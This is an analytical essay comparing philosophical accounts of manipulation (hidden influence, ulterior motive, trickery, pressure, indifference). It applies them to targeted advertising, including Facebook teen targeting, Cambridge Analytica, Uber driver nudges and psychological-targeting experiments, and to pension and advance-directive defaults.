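# Manipulation and influence as concepts for judging technologies that shape beliefs and preferences

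## What manipulation means and how to judge the concept

Manipulation is a form of influence that people generally regard as suspect, even when they cannot say exactly why. In everyday speech the word covers guilt trips, calculated flattery, sly insinuation and pressure from friends. Critics of digital technology now apply it to targeted advertising, app design, recommendation feeds and chatbots. Influence is a much broader category that includes any effect on what a person believes, wants or does, whether intended or not, and whether good or bad. Calling a technology manipulative therefore means more than that it changes people, but philosophers disagree about what else it means. A popular answer is concealment, in which the manipulator influences people without their knowledge and for a hidden purpose. The disagreement matters in practice because a regulator who thinks of manipulation as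 concealment will ask for disclosure, while one who thinks of it as pressure will want a different remedy.

### Between persuasion and coercion

*The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026), Robert Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, opens with an imaginary case in which Tonya plans to do one thing and Irving wants her to do another. He has failed to persuade her with reasons and is unwilling to force her. Noggle lists ten other things he might try. Irving could charm her, exaggerate the advantages of his option, make her feel guilty, or nag. He could persuade her that her friends will scorn her, make her doubt her own judgment so that she relies on his, or let her know that he will sulk. Several of these tactics have everyday names (guilt trip, peer pressure, gaslighting, emotional blackmail). Some mislead Tonya, while others leave her with an accurate picture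 of her situation but make one option more unpleasant.

Irving began with rational persuasion, which is influence by reasons and evidence that the person can weigh and reject, and stopped short of coercion. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) explains both with the example of a car dealership manager who wants her sales staff to work longer hours. She can argue that shoppers stay out later in summer, so late shifts bring in more commission, or she can offer overtime pay. Both are persuasion in the paper's sense, because the staff see what she is doing and can turn her down. She coerces them if she threatens their jobs or puts a gun to their heads, because that leaves them only one acceptable option. Even then, the staff understand what is happening and decide for themselves to comply.

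Many writers place manipulation on a continuum between rational persuasion and coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the idea to a 1986 book on informed consent by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, who describe a doctor who makes it clear that she will be upset if her patient refuses to take a drug. The patient is still not convinced that the drug is the best course. He could refuse, but refusing has become awkward, so he gives in.

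The continuum has an obvious weakness as a definition of manipulation, because a great many things lie between argument and force. Someone who dresses well for a job interview gives the panel little rational basis for judging what he is usually like, and he doesn't force them either, yet hardly anyone would call this manipulation. In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, the Delft philosopher Michael Klenk (2024) argues that if everything that is neither argument nor force counts as manipulation, the requirements designers must meet to make a non-manipulative product become far too strict.

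Noggle separates two questions that people often conflate when arguing about manipulation. The identification question asks which influences are manipulative. The evaluation question asks when manipulation is wrong, and why. An answer to one limits the possible answers to the other. If manipulation includes every influence other than rational persuasion and coercion, and is always wrong, then only rational persuasion is ever legitimate, and wearing a suit to a job interview is wrong, as is gaslighting.

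### The main accounts

Because manipulation contrasts with rational persuasion, it is natural to define it as influence that bypasses reason. The clearest example is subliminal advertising as popularly imagined, where a message to drink Coke flashes by and the viewer buys one without deliberating. Noggle, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks the real power of such techniques is almost certainly wildly exaggerated, but if they worked as imagined, they would plainly be manipulation. However, none of Irving's ten tactics works this way. Tonya thinks about what he does, and his tactics become part of her thinking. A looser definition covers any non-rational influence, but it also covers wearing a suit to an interview, graphic pictures of what smoking does, and the moral appeal to imagine oneself in another person's place. A third option is to treat emotions as part of reason when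 they fit the situation. This is a sensible enough view of emotion, but it leaves open which emotional appeals are manipulative.

Susser and colleagues base their test on awareness rather than reasoning. On their hidden-influence account, manipulation is influence that the person is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. They compare two cases in which a woman loves martinis but ought not to drink. In the first, friends keep offering her the finest martinis until she gives in. In the second, friends who know that she worries about her weight post articles about alcohol and calories where she is likely to see them, and she decides not to drink without ever learning of the plan. Susser and colleagues argue that only the second group manipulates her, even though it steers her towards the decision that she herself thinks better. She had no chance to weigh the second group's plan because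 she didn't know about it, whereas she could resist the martinis as she would any other temptation.

Guilt trips are the standard counterexample to the view that manipulation must be hidden. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, uses a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York. Her father thinks the city is too dangerous, and over a weekend he tells her repeatedly that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. She feels extremely guilty and cancels. Her father does not hide his influence. Nagging is open too, since it would hardly be nagging if nobody noticed it. Susser and colleagues answer such cases with a dilemma: if the target could not resist, the influencer coerced her, and if she could, she acted for bad reasons but the decision was still her own. This answer is consistent, but much of Irving's list would no longer count as manipulation,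 and coercion would have to include a father's reproaches as well as threats at gunpoint.

Klenk has a further objection that does not depend on intuitions about Janice. Suppose a car salesman plays on a customer's pride by asking what her colleagues would think if they saw her in that car, and she sees through him. If manipulation requires successful concealment, he did not manipulate her, so whether a salesman manipulates depends on how alert his customer is. Klenk expects this view to lead to bad policy, because governments find it easier to educate potential victims than to legislate against perpetrators. Susser and colleagues can answer part of this objection. They distinguish manipulation, which has to succeed, from manipulative practices, which a reasonable person would expect to result in manipulation, so a law could forbid the practice whether or not a particular customer noticed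 it.

The hidden-influence account can also count too much as manipulation, since people are unaware of much of what influences them. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has asked whether a government that puts graphic warnings on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them effective. Susser and colleagues think not, because an ordinary smoker can guess why the pictures are there and roughly how they work. But if it turned out that the alcohol lobby had paid officials to introduce the warnings to push smokers toward drinking, the public would rightly feel manipulated.

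In that last example, the picture on the packet is in full view and only its purpose is concealed. Some philosophers treat this as the defining feature of manipulation. On this ulterior-motive account, the attempt to influence may be obvious, but the manipulator hides the reason for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes versions of this view to Radim Belohrad and Gregory Whitfield. Shakespeare's Iago illustrates it well, since Othello knows that Iago is giving him advice but mistakes him for a friend. The teenager who nags a parent for a new phone counts against the account, because she wants exactly what she appears to want. Klenk offers a case from online marketing. Zaire, an expert in behavioural targeting who had no plans for children, begins to see advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows that the advertisers want her money and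 how they found her, but she still begins to doubt her decision. Whitfield falls back on a weaker requirement, that manipulators need only be able to deny their intentions plausibly, but a nagging teenager may not need even that.

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, instead defines manipulation by the direction of the influence. He compares a person's beliefs, desires and emotions to levers, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true and relevant, desires should match what the person thinks she has reason to do, and emotions should suit the situation. A manipulator tries to move a lever away from what he himself considers its ideal setting. Philosophers call this a trickery account. Iago fits it because he offers evidence he knows to be worthless and stirs up jealousy he knows to be groundless. The account also explains why the same technique can be innocent in one case and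 manipulative in another. Describing starving children in vivid detail is moral persuasion if the speaker wants the listener to give their suffering the weight he thinks it deserves. Using the same methods to stir up an emotion the speaker thinks unwarranted is manipulation.

Two kinds of case cause trouble here. The first is pressure without trickery. If Irving sincerely threatens to end his friendship with Tonya, her belief that he will do so is true and relevant, and her dismay is fitting. The second is the sincere influencer. Noggle measures manipulation against the influencer's own ideals, so a racist who honestly believes that people ought to feel racial fear does not manipulate them by stirring it up. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, illustrates the problem with a school principal who speaks condescendingly to a student from an oppressed group to instil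 the fear he thinks proper for her. Werner then imagines Egon, who believes that other people are in their ideal state when they serve him. On Noggle's definition, Egon can lie and play on people's emotions without manipulating anyone, as long as it serves him. This conclusion is hard to accept, but Noggle accepts it for the sincere racist and adds that sincere racism may be worse than the manipulative kind.

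Pressure accounts start from the cases that trickery accounts leave out, such as emotional blackmail and the disappointed doctor. In these cases the manipulator makes it harder to refuse, though not so hard that no reasonable person could. Manipulation doesn't always involve pressure, since Iago manipulates Othello without any, and most defenders of the idea claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation. Defining manipulation as trickery or pressure covers both kinds of case but doesn't explain what they have in common. Noggle's recent proposal, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy dates to 2025, is that both induce mistakes. Trickery produces a faulty belief or feeling, and pressure works when the target gives in against her own better judgment. But probably not everyone who yields to a sulking friend acts against her better judgment, since some people reasonably decide that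 avoiding a quarrel matters more than how they spend the evening.

Klenk's indifference account locates what cases of manipulation have in common in the manipulator's attitude. The 2021 version has two conditions: a manipulator M aims for a person S to do, think or feel b by some method m, and M disregards whether m reveals to S whatever reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling b. M uses what works and need not want to deceive or harm anyone. The account covers both open and hidden manipulation. In a "roach motel", for example, a company makes a subscription so tiresome to cancel that customers give up. The customer can see what is going on, and the obstacles give her no reason to stay. The account can also apply to automated systems that have no intentions.

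The weakness of Klenk's definition is its breadth. It counts as a manipulator any seller who wants the sale and does not care whether his pitch shows the buyer what reasons he has. It also covers many parents of small children and, it seems, the candidate in the interview suit. In *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, Jongepier and Klenk discuss a politician who finds that voters care about the environment, gives them good arguments for protecting it, and wins office without caring about it herself. They count her as a manipulator. A voter might reply that the arguments were sound and that he judged them for himself. I think this is a fair reply, because her motives are more a reason to distrust her later conduct than a defect in how she changed his mind. Klenk's defence is that manipulation, as he defines it, need not be bad. That makes the definition coherent, but calling something manipulation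 is then a much weaker criticism.

### One message under six accounts

Klenk imagines a generative AI health assistant that looks at a user's recent purchases and writes, "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal". He uses the example to show that designers need a criterion for manipulation before anyone can classify the message, and he does not classify it himself. Applying each account to the message gives the following results.

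| Account | Fact that decides the matter | Result for the message |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | Whether any appeal to feeling counts as going around reason | Manipulation on the loose reading; on the literal reading no, since the user can still think it over |
| Hidden influence | What the user knows or could easily find out | Not manipulation if the user knows that the assistant reads his purchases and wants to change his diet |
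| Ulterior motive | Whose purpose the message serves | Not manipulation if the aim is his health; manipulation if the aim is, say, to sell him a meal plan |
| Trickery | Whether the designers think shame is fitting | Not manipulation if they sincerely do; manipulation if they know that one meal does not warrant it |
| Pressure | Whether shame raises the cost of ignoring the advice | Probably manipulation |
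| Indifference | Why the designers or the system selected this wording | Manipulation if shame simply changed more orders; not if the aim was to show him a reason to eat differently |

The wording is the same in every row, but an investigator would need different evidence for each: the user's knowledge, the company's business model, the designers' beliefs, or a record of how the system came to select the sentence. Klenk makes a related point about software that tries to detect manipulation in text. The sentence "you promised to give it to me!" can be part of a guilt trip or a benign conversation, and it is impossible to tell which from the words alone.

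### When manipulation is wrong

Even if the message to the dieter is manipulation, it does not follow that the assistant should never send it. Few philosophers hold that manipulation is always wrong, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why by changing the story of Irving and Tonya. Tonya is now a terrorist who has hidden a bomb in a city, and Irving is the interrogator who has to find it. Almost nobody thinks that Irving must let the bomb explode rather than guilt-trip her. One view is that there is still something wrong with his manipulation but the lives at stake outweigh it, so he ought to use an honest method if he has one. Another is that the usual presumption against manipulation does not apply here at all, just as it does not apply to misdirection in a game. Marcia Baron combines the two views. She holds that there is nothing wrong with manipulation in some settings,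 and that in all others there is always a reason against it, which other considerations may outweigh.

It is hard to explain why manipulation is wrong. Harm is only part of the explanation, because people object to manipulation even when it benefits the target. A second explanation is that manipulation undermines autonomy, a person's capacity to govern her own life. Noggle gives a difficult case for this explanation, in which Tonya has left an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into keeping to her decision. Irving has arguably supported her autonomy, yet it would have been better to find another way. Defenders of the autonomy explanation can reply that he undermined her autonomy briefly but strengthened it over time. A third explanation is that the manipulator has the wrong attitude towards the target. In Claudia Mills's phrase, the manipulator treats reasons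 as "causal levers", and will use a bad reason as readily as a good one if it moves the person.

Two sceptical positions matter for rules based on the concept of manipulation. Shlomo Cohen argued in 2025 that manipulation is not typically bad, since much of it smooths over awkwardness and helps people get along. Sophie Gibert argued in 2023 that when manipulation is wrong, it is wrong only because it infringes some other right. If Gibert is correct, finding that an app manipulates its users at most suggests that it wrongs them, and showing that it does requires naming the right it infringes. Her critics doubt that such a right can be found in every case.

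### How to choose a concept

Klenk describes two standards for choosing between rival definitions of manipulation. A definition meets the narrow standard if it captures all and only the cases of manipulation. The broad standard also covers whether designers and regulators can apply the definition, and whether the effects of using it are morally acceptable. He compares definitions to searchlights, which bring some things into view and leave others in the dark.

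The two standards can lead to different verdicts on the hidden-influence account. Klenk thinks it fails the narrow standard because it excludes an estate agent who fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies for buyers who know what he is doing, and includes many unnoticed mental shortcuts that serve people well. On the broad standard, it has the advantage of seeming easy to apply, though Klenk worries that it could shift the burden onto victims. A definition that joins several criteria with "or" misses fewer cases but is harder to act on, because a remedy for one kind of manipulation may do nothing about another. A disclaimer, for example, exposes a hidden influence but does not weaken a guilt trip. Klenk concedes that there is no settled answer to how much weight practical considerations deserve against accuracy. Sunstein doubts that the everyday concept has a precise definition, and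 he thinks an approximate one is enough for a legal right against the kinds of manipulation that governments ought to regulate.

A concept of manipulation can fail in three ways. It can miss real manipulation, as the hidden-influence account misses Janice's guilt trip. It can count harmless influence as manipulation, as the loose version of bypassing reason counts the interview suit. Philosophers spend most of their effort on these two errors, which they find by comparing definitions with cases. The third failure is that harms other than manipulation can go unnoticed, which a better definition would not fix. Klenk notes that an application that does not manipulate anyone may still raise other ethical problems, such as privacy. Noggle's sincere racist is a human example. The harm may also build up slowly, as when a system that is open, well meant and agreed to leaves people responding to its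 prompts as predictably as simple machines would. The narrow standard cannot reveal this kind of failure, because the definition is right to exclude such cases. The broad standard can reveal it if regulators ask only about manipulation and treat whatever passes that test as acceptable.

Barnhill, in her chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's volume, suggests a way to avoid getting stuck on definitions. She proposes identifying the specific feature that leads people to call an online influence manipulative, then asking whether influence with that feature is a problem. Most of the candidate features appear in the accounts above, and they reduce to four questions that apply to any technology that shapes beliefs or preferences.

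1. Was the influence hidden, so that the person did not notice it and could not easily have found out about it?
2. Did anyone have an ulterior purpose, one that the person would not have guessed from what was in plain view?
3. Did the influence go around the person's reasoning, whether by misleading it, wearing it down or never engaging it?
4. If the answer to all three is no, what harm remains?

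## Targeted advertising to teenagers and voters

Targeted advertising should be the easiest case for the view that manipulation is hidden influence. An advertiser on a social network can use facts about a person that she has never told anyone, while she sees only the advertisement. Susser and colleagues developed their account of manipulation with such practices in mind. They start from three news stories from 2017 and 2018, about unhappy teenagers, American voters and Uber drivers.

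### The three stories

In May 2017 an Australian newspaper reported that it had obtained an internal Facebook strategy document describing how advertisers could reach teenagers as young as fourteen when they felt vulnerable. Facebook could reportedly work out in real time, from posts, pictures and other activity, when a young person felt "stressed", "anxious", "useless" or "a failure". Facebook called the report misleading. It said the research helped marketers understand how people express themselves and was not used to target advertisements, but it did not deny that the research could be used that way. The leak is therefore evidence of what Facebook thought it could do. The claim that an advertiser ever reached an unhappy fourteen-year-old this way remained an allegation, although Susser and colleagues write on their opening page as if journalists had established it.

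Cambridge Analytica was a consultancy that worked for Donald Trump's campaign in 2016. Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology lecturer at the University of Cambridge, had paid American voters a few dollars each to take a personality quiz and give him access to their Facebook accounts. A few hundred thousand did. Facebook at that time also let developers see the accounts of a quiz-taker's friends, so the firm obtained data on tens of millions of people, up to 87 million by Facebook's own estimate.

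It is much less certain what the firm, which closed in 2018, achieved with the data. Alexander Nix, its chief executive, boasted in 2016 that the firm could predict the personality of every adult in the United States and choose messages to suit. Christopher Wylie, a co-founder who became a whistleblower, said that the firm had targeted people's "inner demons". Both had reason to describe the method as powerful, since Nix was selling it and Wylie was denouncing it. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* recounts that a British parliamentary committee judged such targeting "more invasive than obviously false information", but this criticism of the tactic does not establish how many votes it changed.

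The evidence about Uber is better. Noam Scheiber of the New York Times drew on interviews with several dozen Uber officials, drivers and social scientists, and academic researchers had collected some of the company's messages. Uber treats its drivers as independent contractors, so it cannot order them to work a shift. It benefits from having many drivers on the road, but each driver does best when there are few, because scarcity raises fares. When a driver tried to log off, the app might display a message that demand was very high in his area, or that he was ten dollars away from making $330, an arbitrary target. It lined up the next passenger before the current ride had ended. It also displayed "heat maps" that mixed current demand with predicted demand, so a driver could set off for a district that only looked busy. Some Uber staff wrote to drivers under female names, because experiments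 suggested that the mostly male workforce would respond better.

Susser and colleagues count Uber's heat maps as manipulative because the maps misled drivers about what they were looking at. They do not count the automatic queue or the log-off messages, since drivers probably understood what the app was doing and felt pressured rather than tricked. The messages could become manipulative if Uber secretly timed them for days when a driver's bills were due. These judgments apply the hidden-influence account consistently, but a driver who works another hour to reach a meaningless round number may not think the distinction between pressure and trickery matters much. Susser and colleagues allow that there may be other objections to the queue but do not pursue them.

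They have no such hesitation about the other two stories. They call the practice in the Facebook document manipulative "beyond any doubt" because it is hidden, aimed at individuals and designed to exploit a weakness. The only question they leave open is whether Facebook engaged in it. They condemn Cambridge Analytica on the same grounds, though they say the extent of its success is a mystery.

### Why hidden targeting is wrong

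Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) give the argument behind these verdicts in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*. Most of what people do now leaves a digital record, and companies combine these records into profiles that can hold thousands of entries on one person. A profile can reveal weaknesses particular to that person, such as a worry about money or a bad week at school. Unlike a billboard, which can exploit only weaknesses that most passers-by share, a platform can also exploit these individual ones. It is arranged differently for each user, adjusts to what she does next, and can send her a notification when she is most likely to give in. The legal scholar Karen Yeung calls this "hypernudging".

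The next step in the argument is that people who are used to a phone stop paying attention to it. They look through it, as they look through a pair of glasses, at whatever they are reading or buying, and rarely think about how someone has arranged the screen. This is the weakest step, because someone who has stopped noticing an app's layout can easily notice it again by looking, so the layout is not hidden in the required sense. But she cannot discover by looking why an advertisement reached her today and did not reach her sister, and that is enough to support the argument.

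Hidden targeting matters because it threatens both of the conditions that philosophers often set for an autonomous choice, competence and authenticity. The person must be able to think her options through and act on the result, and she must be able, on reflection, to endorse her motives as her own. Susser and colleagues imagine a psychiatrist whose advertisements appear only to people whom a platform suspects of depression, at the times of day when it thinks they feel worst. A woman who books an appointment might say that she had finally decided to get help, without knowing that someone else had picked the moment because of the state she was in.

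Susser and colleagues accept that targeted people waste money and that this matters, but they regard it as a consequence of the damage to autonomy, since people who cannot direct their own decisions will often fail to protect their interests. Financial loss cannot be the whole explanation of the harm, because the psychiatrist's patient's appointment may be well worth what she pays, and a voter spends nothing. On this view, even a manipulator who secretly gets someone to eat well and exercise harms him in one respect, by making it hard for him to understand his own conduct. Susser and colleagues quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose the furniture for his apartment himself even though a decorator might do it better.

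Critics can object that nobody knows all the causes of her choices. Upbringing, class and fashion shape people without their noticing, yet we do not usually say that these people have lost authorship of their lives. Susser and colleagues reply that people expect influences of that kind, but do not expect, and should not have to expect, someone to interfere deliberately with their decisions. They also hold that an advertiser can manipulate a person into doing what she would have done anyway, because the harm is to the process of deciding. But how much hidden targeting should worry anyone depends a good deal on whether it works.

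### Does psychological targeting work?

*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) reports the best-known field experiments. Facebook did not let advertisers select users by personality, so the researchers targeted them by their Likes, the pages and interests they had endorsed. Using a database of millions of people's Likes and personality scores, they picked Likes associated with high or low extraversion ("Making People Laugh" for extraverts, "Stargate" for introverts). They wrote advertisements for a British beauty retailer in two styles, one for each group, and showed both styles to both groups of women. A second experiment did the same for a crossword app and openness to experience, the preference for novelty over convention. In the third, they promoted a puzzle game to an audience that tended to be introverted,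 and compared the company's usual text ("Ready? FIRE!") with a gentler one ("Phew! Hard day?").

| Experiment by Matz and colleagues | Actions per 100,000 people, matched advertisement | Actions per 100,000 people, comparison | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty retailer, purchases | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Crossword app, installs | 661 | 507 | 154 |
| Puzzle game, installs | 374 | 324 | 50 |

Women were 1.54 times as likely to buy from the beauty retailer when the advertisement matched their personality, but purchases were rare either way, with 238 among about 1.58 million women shown a matching advertisement and 152 among 1.55 million shown a mismatched one. Matching made no difference to how many clicked. The crossword result came from people low in openness. Those high in openness installed the app slightly less often after seeing the advertisement written for them (0.48% against 0.53%),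 a difference that could easily be due to chance. Matz and colleagues think their figures understate what is possible, because they judged each person's personality from a single Like.

Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018), in *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity*, doubt that the experiments show cause and effect. An advertiser on Facebook chooses an audience, but Facebook's software chooses which members of that audience see each advertisement, favouring those likely to respond. The women who saw the lively advertisement may therefore have already differed from those who saw the quiet one. In their *Reply to Eckles et al*, the original researchers agreed that such software can threaten field studies in general but thought it very unlikely to explain their results. The design of the first two experiments partly guards against the problem. If the software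 had merely found keener shoppers for one advertisement, sales from that advertisement would have risen in both audiences, and comparing the audiences would have cancelled this out. The design does not help if the software selected people differently within each audience.

The dispute now extends well beyond personality targeting. Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, argue that when marketers use a platform's tools to compare two advertisements, they cannot separate the effect of the content from the effect of who received it. Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, are more optimistic, finding that tests in which Facebook's owner, Meta, withholds a campaign from a random group of users give valid results, and that experimenters can reduce the problem when comparing two advertisements.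 Their findings should improve future experiments but cannot correct those of 2017. Psychological matching probably has some effect on small purchases, but nobody knows its size with much confidence.

Researchers can avoid the delivery software by recruiting people for a survey, though this is less realistic. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* used ChatGPT to write advertisements for a weekend in Rome and for Nike sneakers, tailored to the personality scores of 297 participants. It compared these with generic advertisements and presents the comparison as further evidence that personalisation works. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) reviews several earlier studies with similar findings, though at least one measured whether people intended to engage with an advertisement, which is very different from buying something or voting.

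The 2025 experiments in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* used political advertisements that either did or did not match participants' openness to experience. The matched advertisements kept an advantage even when people had been warned. If targeted advertising gets its power from concealment, the warning should have removed that advantage. Susser and colleagues can reply that, as they had already written, a bare notice is not enough and people also need to know who is targeting them, by what strategy, and why. But hardly anyone will ever know that much about an advertisement. And if fully informed people proved just as easy to persuade, then on the hidden-influence account the same advertisement would be manipulative before the explanation but not after it, even though its effect had not changed.

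The strongest evidence on elections comes from an experiment with 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users before the 2020 American presidential election. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, worked with Meta to remove political advertisements from the feeds of a randomly chosen part of each group for the last six weeks of the campaign. They found no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarisation, opinions of the candidates or turnout. Most presidential advertisements went to the party's own supporters, and the most common kind asked for money. The experiment was too small to exclude slight effects on voting. According to a research brief from the Cato Institute, $1,000 of advertising produced at most 8.7 votes from people who would not otherwise have voted, or a net gain of at most 30 votes when people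 who switched candidates are included. Earlier research estimated that television advertising produced about 6 votes for the same money.

A campaign could therefore have good reason to buy such advertisements even though their effect is too small for an experiment on more than 60,000 people to detect. Allcott and colleagues removed all kinds of political advertisements, so they did not test Cambridge Analytica's method specifically. Still, their result makes it hard to believe that ordinary targeting lets campaigns steer voters at will.

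### Objections about power

Benn and Lazar (2021), in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, accept that targeted advertising has little effect on any one person, but argue that critics have focused on the wrong kind of objection. They separate interactional objections, which concern what one party does to another, from structural objections, which concern the power and aggregate effects that many such acts create. They argue that the three usual complaints against targeting, about privacy, exploitation and manipulation, are each stronger in structural form.

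The first concern is privacy. A platform may know what music a man plays and which sites he visits, and a model trained on other people's data may link this pattern to being gay. Benn and Lazar doubt the objection that the data are his and the platform has no right to use them. They argue that he and the platform produced the data together, that no single item is sensitive, and that drawing a sound inference from what one legitimately knows is not wrong in itself. He also cannot protect himself by refusing consent. If data from one user in five are enough to train the model, his refusal achieves almost nothing once that many have agreed, and his only real alternative is to stay off the internet. Consent given under those conditions does not justify much. Benn and Lazar think the better objection is that advertising revenue gives companies a lasting reason to record more and more of life,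 and that a society where a few people can assemble the record is less free and less equal even if they seldom look at it.

Benn and Lazar treat exploitation in a similar way. Because one person's data are worth almost nothing, they compare users to millions of people who each own a piece of a priceless jigsaw puzzle, with many duplicates of every piece. A collector buys a full set cheaply and spends a fortune putting it together. No single seller has much to complain about, but the sellers together made the picture possible and have no say in what happens to it. Benn and Lazar point out that during the COVID-19 pandemic, executives of Apple and Google decided how to weigh privacy against public health in the use of location data, a decision that would normally belong to elected officials.

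Unlike Susser and colleagues, they deny that manipulation must be covert. Many of our weaknesses affect us just as strongly when we know that someone is exploiting them. They also think that most online advertising only matches products with likely buyers, that it usually fails, and that little is at stake when it succeeds. They worry instead about "stochastic manipulation", in which an intervention is unlikely to change any one person's behaviour but has a considerable effect on a group.

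Suppose a campaign reaches 50 million people and raises the share who take the action it promotes from 20 in every thousand to 21. As a result, 50,000 more people act, for a total of 1.05 million. If the campaign put nobody off, a million of them would have acted anyway, so each has only a one in 21 chance of being someone it influenced. None of the 50,000 it did influence could prove it, so a law that requires an identifiable victim would never apply.

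One person in a thousand, or 50,000 in 50 million, is a figure chosen for convenience, and the experiments suggest it is realistic for some campaigns but not others. Taken at face value, the crossword result would mean about 77,000 extra installs among 50 million people, and the beauty retailer's about 2,700 extra purchases. In an election, rival campaigns may cancel each other out, and 50,000 votes would change the outcome only if they fell where the contest was close.

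Benn and Lazar infer that stochastic manipulation does not seriously wrong individuals, partly because someone whose attempt is unlikely to succeed shows less disrespect than someone who is sure of succeeding. This is difficult to accept in the case of the teenagers. An advertiser who plays on a fourteen-year-old's feeling of failure does not seem to respect her more because the advertisement works on only one child in a thousand. Benn and Lazar do call the targeting of depressed users an extreme case, and say they leave the most egregious practices aside to judge ordinary ones. The clearest example for Susser and colleagues therefore lies largely outside Benn and Lazar's argument, and the interactional objection still seems the right one in that case.

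Benn and Lazar's main concern is that targeting gives a small group of people great power over whole populations. They add that it damages democratic debate even where it fails, because people tend to think it works on others but not on themselves. They ask us to imagine that some of our fellow citizens might be Cylons, robots in the television series *Battlestar Galactica* that look exactly like humans and can be reprogrammed by a central controller. Nobody would know how many there were, but the suspicion alone would make it pointless to argue with a stranger about politics. If they are right, exaggerated accounts of what Cambridge Analytica could do were themselves harmful. Benn and Lazar also object that only the companies can know how well the influence works. Allcott and colleagues have since published some of this information, but they needed Meta's cooperation to get it.

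### Is this still an argument about manipulation?

Benn and Lazar describe stochastic manipulation as a kind of manipulation that exploits weaknesses in how groups make decisions, especially our failure to coordinate. One of their examples is the Amazon Prime badge. Each shopper who follows it may get a good deal, but together they help put Amazon's competitors out of business. This stretches the concept of manipulation a long way, because the badge need not undermine any shopper's judgment, and shoppers as a whole were not trying to reach a joint decision that someone could have subverted.

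One way to test the argument is to consider a case without manipulation, in which a platform moves the same 50,000 people by showing them accurate information and good arguments, openly labelled, on a subject its owners have chosen. This is rational persuasion, because each person could weigh the message and reject it. The objection about power still applies almost in full, since the owners alone decide what 50 million people will hear about, and nobody elected them. The worry about the Cylons no longer applies, because it depends on the belief that other citizens cannot be persuaded by argument. So part of the case extends the concept of manipulation from individuals to public debate, but the part that Benn and Lazar consider deepest does not need that concept.

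That deepest part concerns legitimacy, meaning whether those who hold power have the right to it. A platform's power grew out of private business, so its only claim to authority is that users agreed to it, and Benn and Lazar argue that such agreement authorises very little. They do not claim to have a remedy. Holding platforms to common standards requires a central authority with even more power, and they distrust companies in that role because they answer to nobody, and governments because they are already too strong. A rule against manipulation could stop a platform from selling access to unhappy teenagers, but the platform's owners would still choose which true messages to show 50 million voters.

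## Pension defaults and disclosed nudges

Workplace pensions are a milder case than targeted advertising. Many American employers offer a 401(k), a retirement account into which employees pay part of their salary and to which the employer often contributes too. An employer can leave new staff out of the plan until they sign up, or enrol them automatically and let them opt out. Employees have the same options under both arrangements, but the default, which takes effect if they do nothing, is different. Automatic enrolment is a standard example of what Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler call a nudge. A nudge predictably changes behaviour through the way a choice is presented, without forbidding any option or significantly changing the financial incentives, and it must be easy and cheap to avoid.

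### How much a default changes

Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, compared employees hired before and after automatic enrolment and found significantly higher participation in the later group. Many of the later employees also kept the contribution rate and investment fund that the employer had preselected, a combination few earlier employees had chosen. Madrian and Shea suggest that inertia may explain this, and that employees may also have taken the default as investment advice. The difference matters for judging manipulation because an employee who follows what she takes to be advice has a reason for her choice, even if a weak one, while an employee can keep the default out of inertia without any reason.

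However, signing up more employees may increase saving only slightly. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) studied nine firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both, between 2005 and 2011. It compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. Extrapolating from the first year of employment, as the early research suggested doing, would have put the average gain in saving at 2.6% of income. The paper's estimate was 0.6%. The four firms that introduced automatic enrolment alone also averaged 0.6%, which is about $300 a year on a salary of $50,000.

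Much of the early effect disappears because employees who have to sign up for themselves gradually do so. Others change jobs before they are entitled to keep the employer's contributions, and people who leave a firm cash out 42% of the money in their accounts. Employees also reject defaults more often than the early studies suggested. Across 21 plans with automatic increases, only 43% accepted the first increase and 29% the third. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that nine firms are a small sample, but they cite larger datasets in which job changes and withdrawals also reduce the gains. A default strongly affects who is in the plan during the first year but has a much weaker effect on long-run savings.

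### Telling people about the default

The philosopher Luc Bovens wrote in 2009 that nudges of this kind "typically work best in the dark". If he was right, governments have to choose between being honest about a nudge and making it effective. A House of Lords report of 2011 treated covertness as a main test of whether a nudge is defensible, but it required only that a perceptive person could work out that a nudge was in play, partly because telling everyone directly might weaken the effect.

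Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015), in *Warning*, tested this with advance directives, which state what medical care people would want if they became too ill to say. The participants were Carnegie Mellon University alumni and New York Times readers, about 50 years old on average. (The article gives their number as 758 in one place and 1,027 in another.) They filled in a hypothetical directive online, choosing an overall goal and then accepting or declining five treatments, such as dialysis and a feeding tube. The researchers randomly gave each participant a form with the answers already ticked, either for comfort, which meant declining the treatments, or for prolonging life. Some participants learned about the defaults before they began, and the rest only after they had finished. Everyone then completed a second form with nothing ticked.

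| What participants knew | Chose comfort, comfort default | Chose comfort, life-prolonging default | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (first form) | 46.9% | 30.2% | 16.7 points |
| Told beforehand (first form) | 50.7% | 41.2% | 9.5 points |
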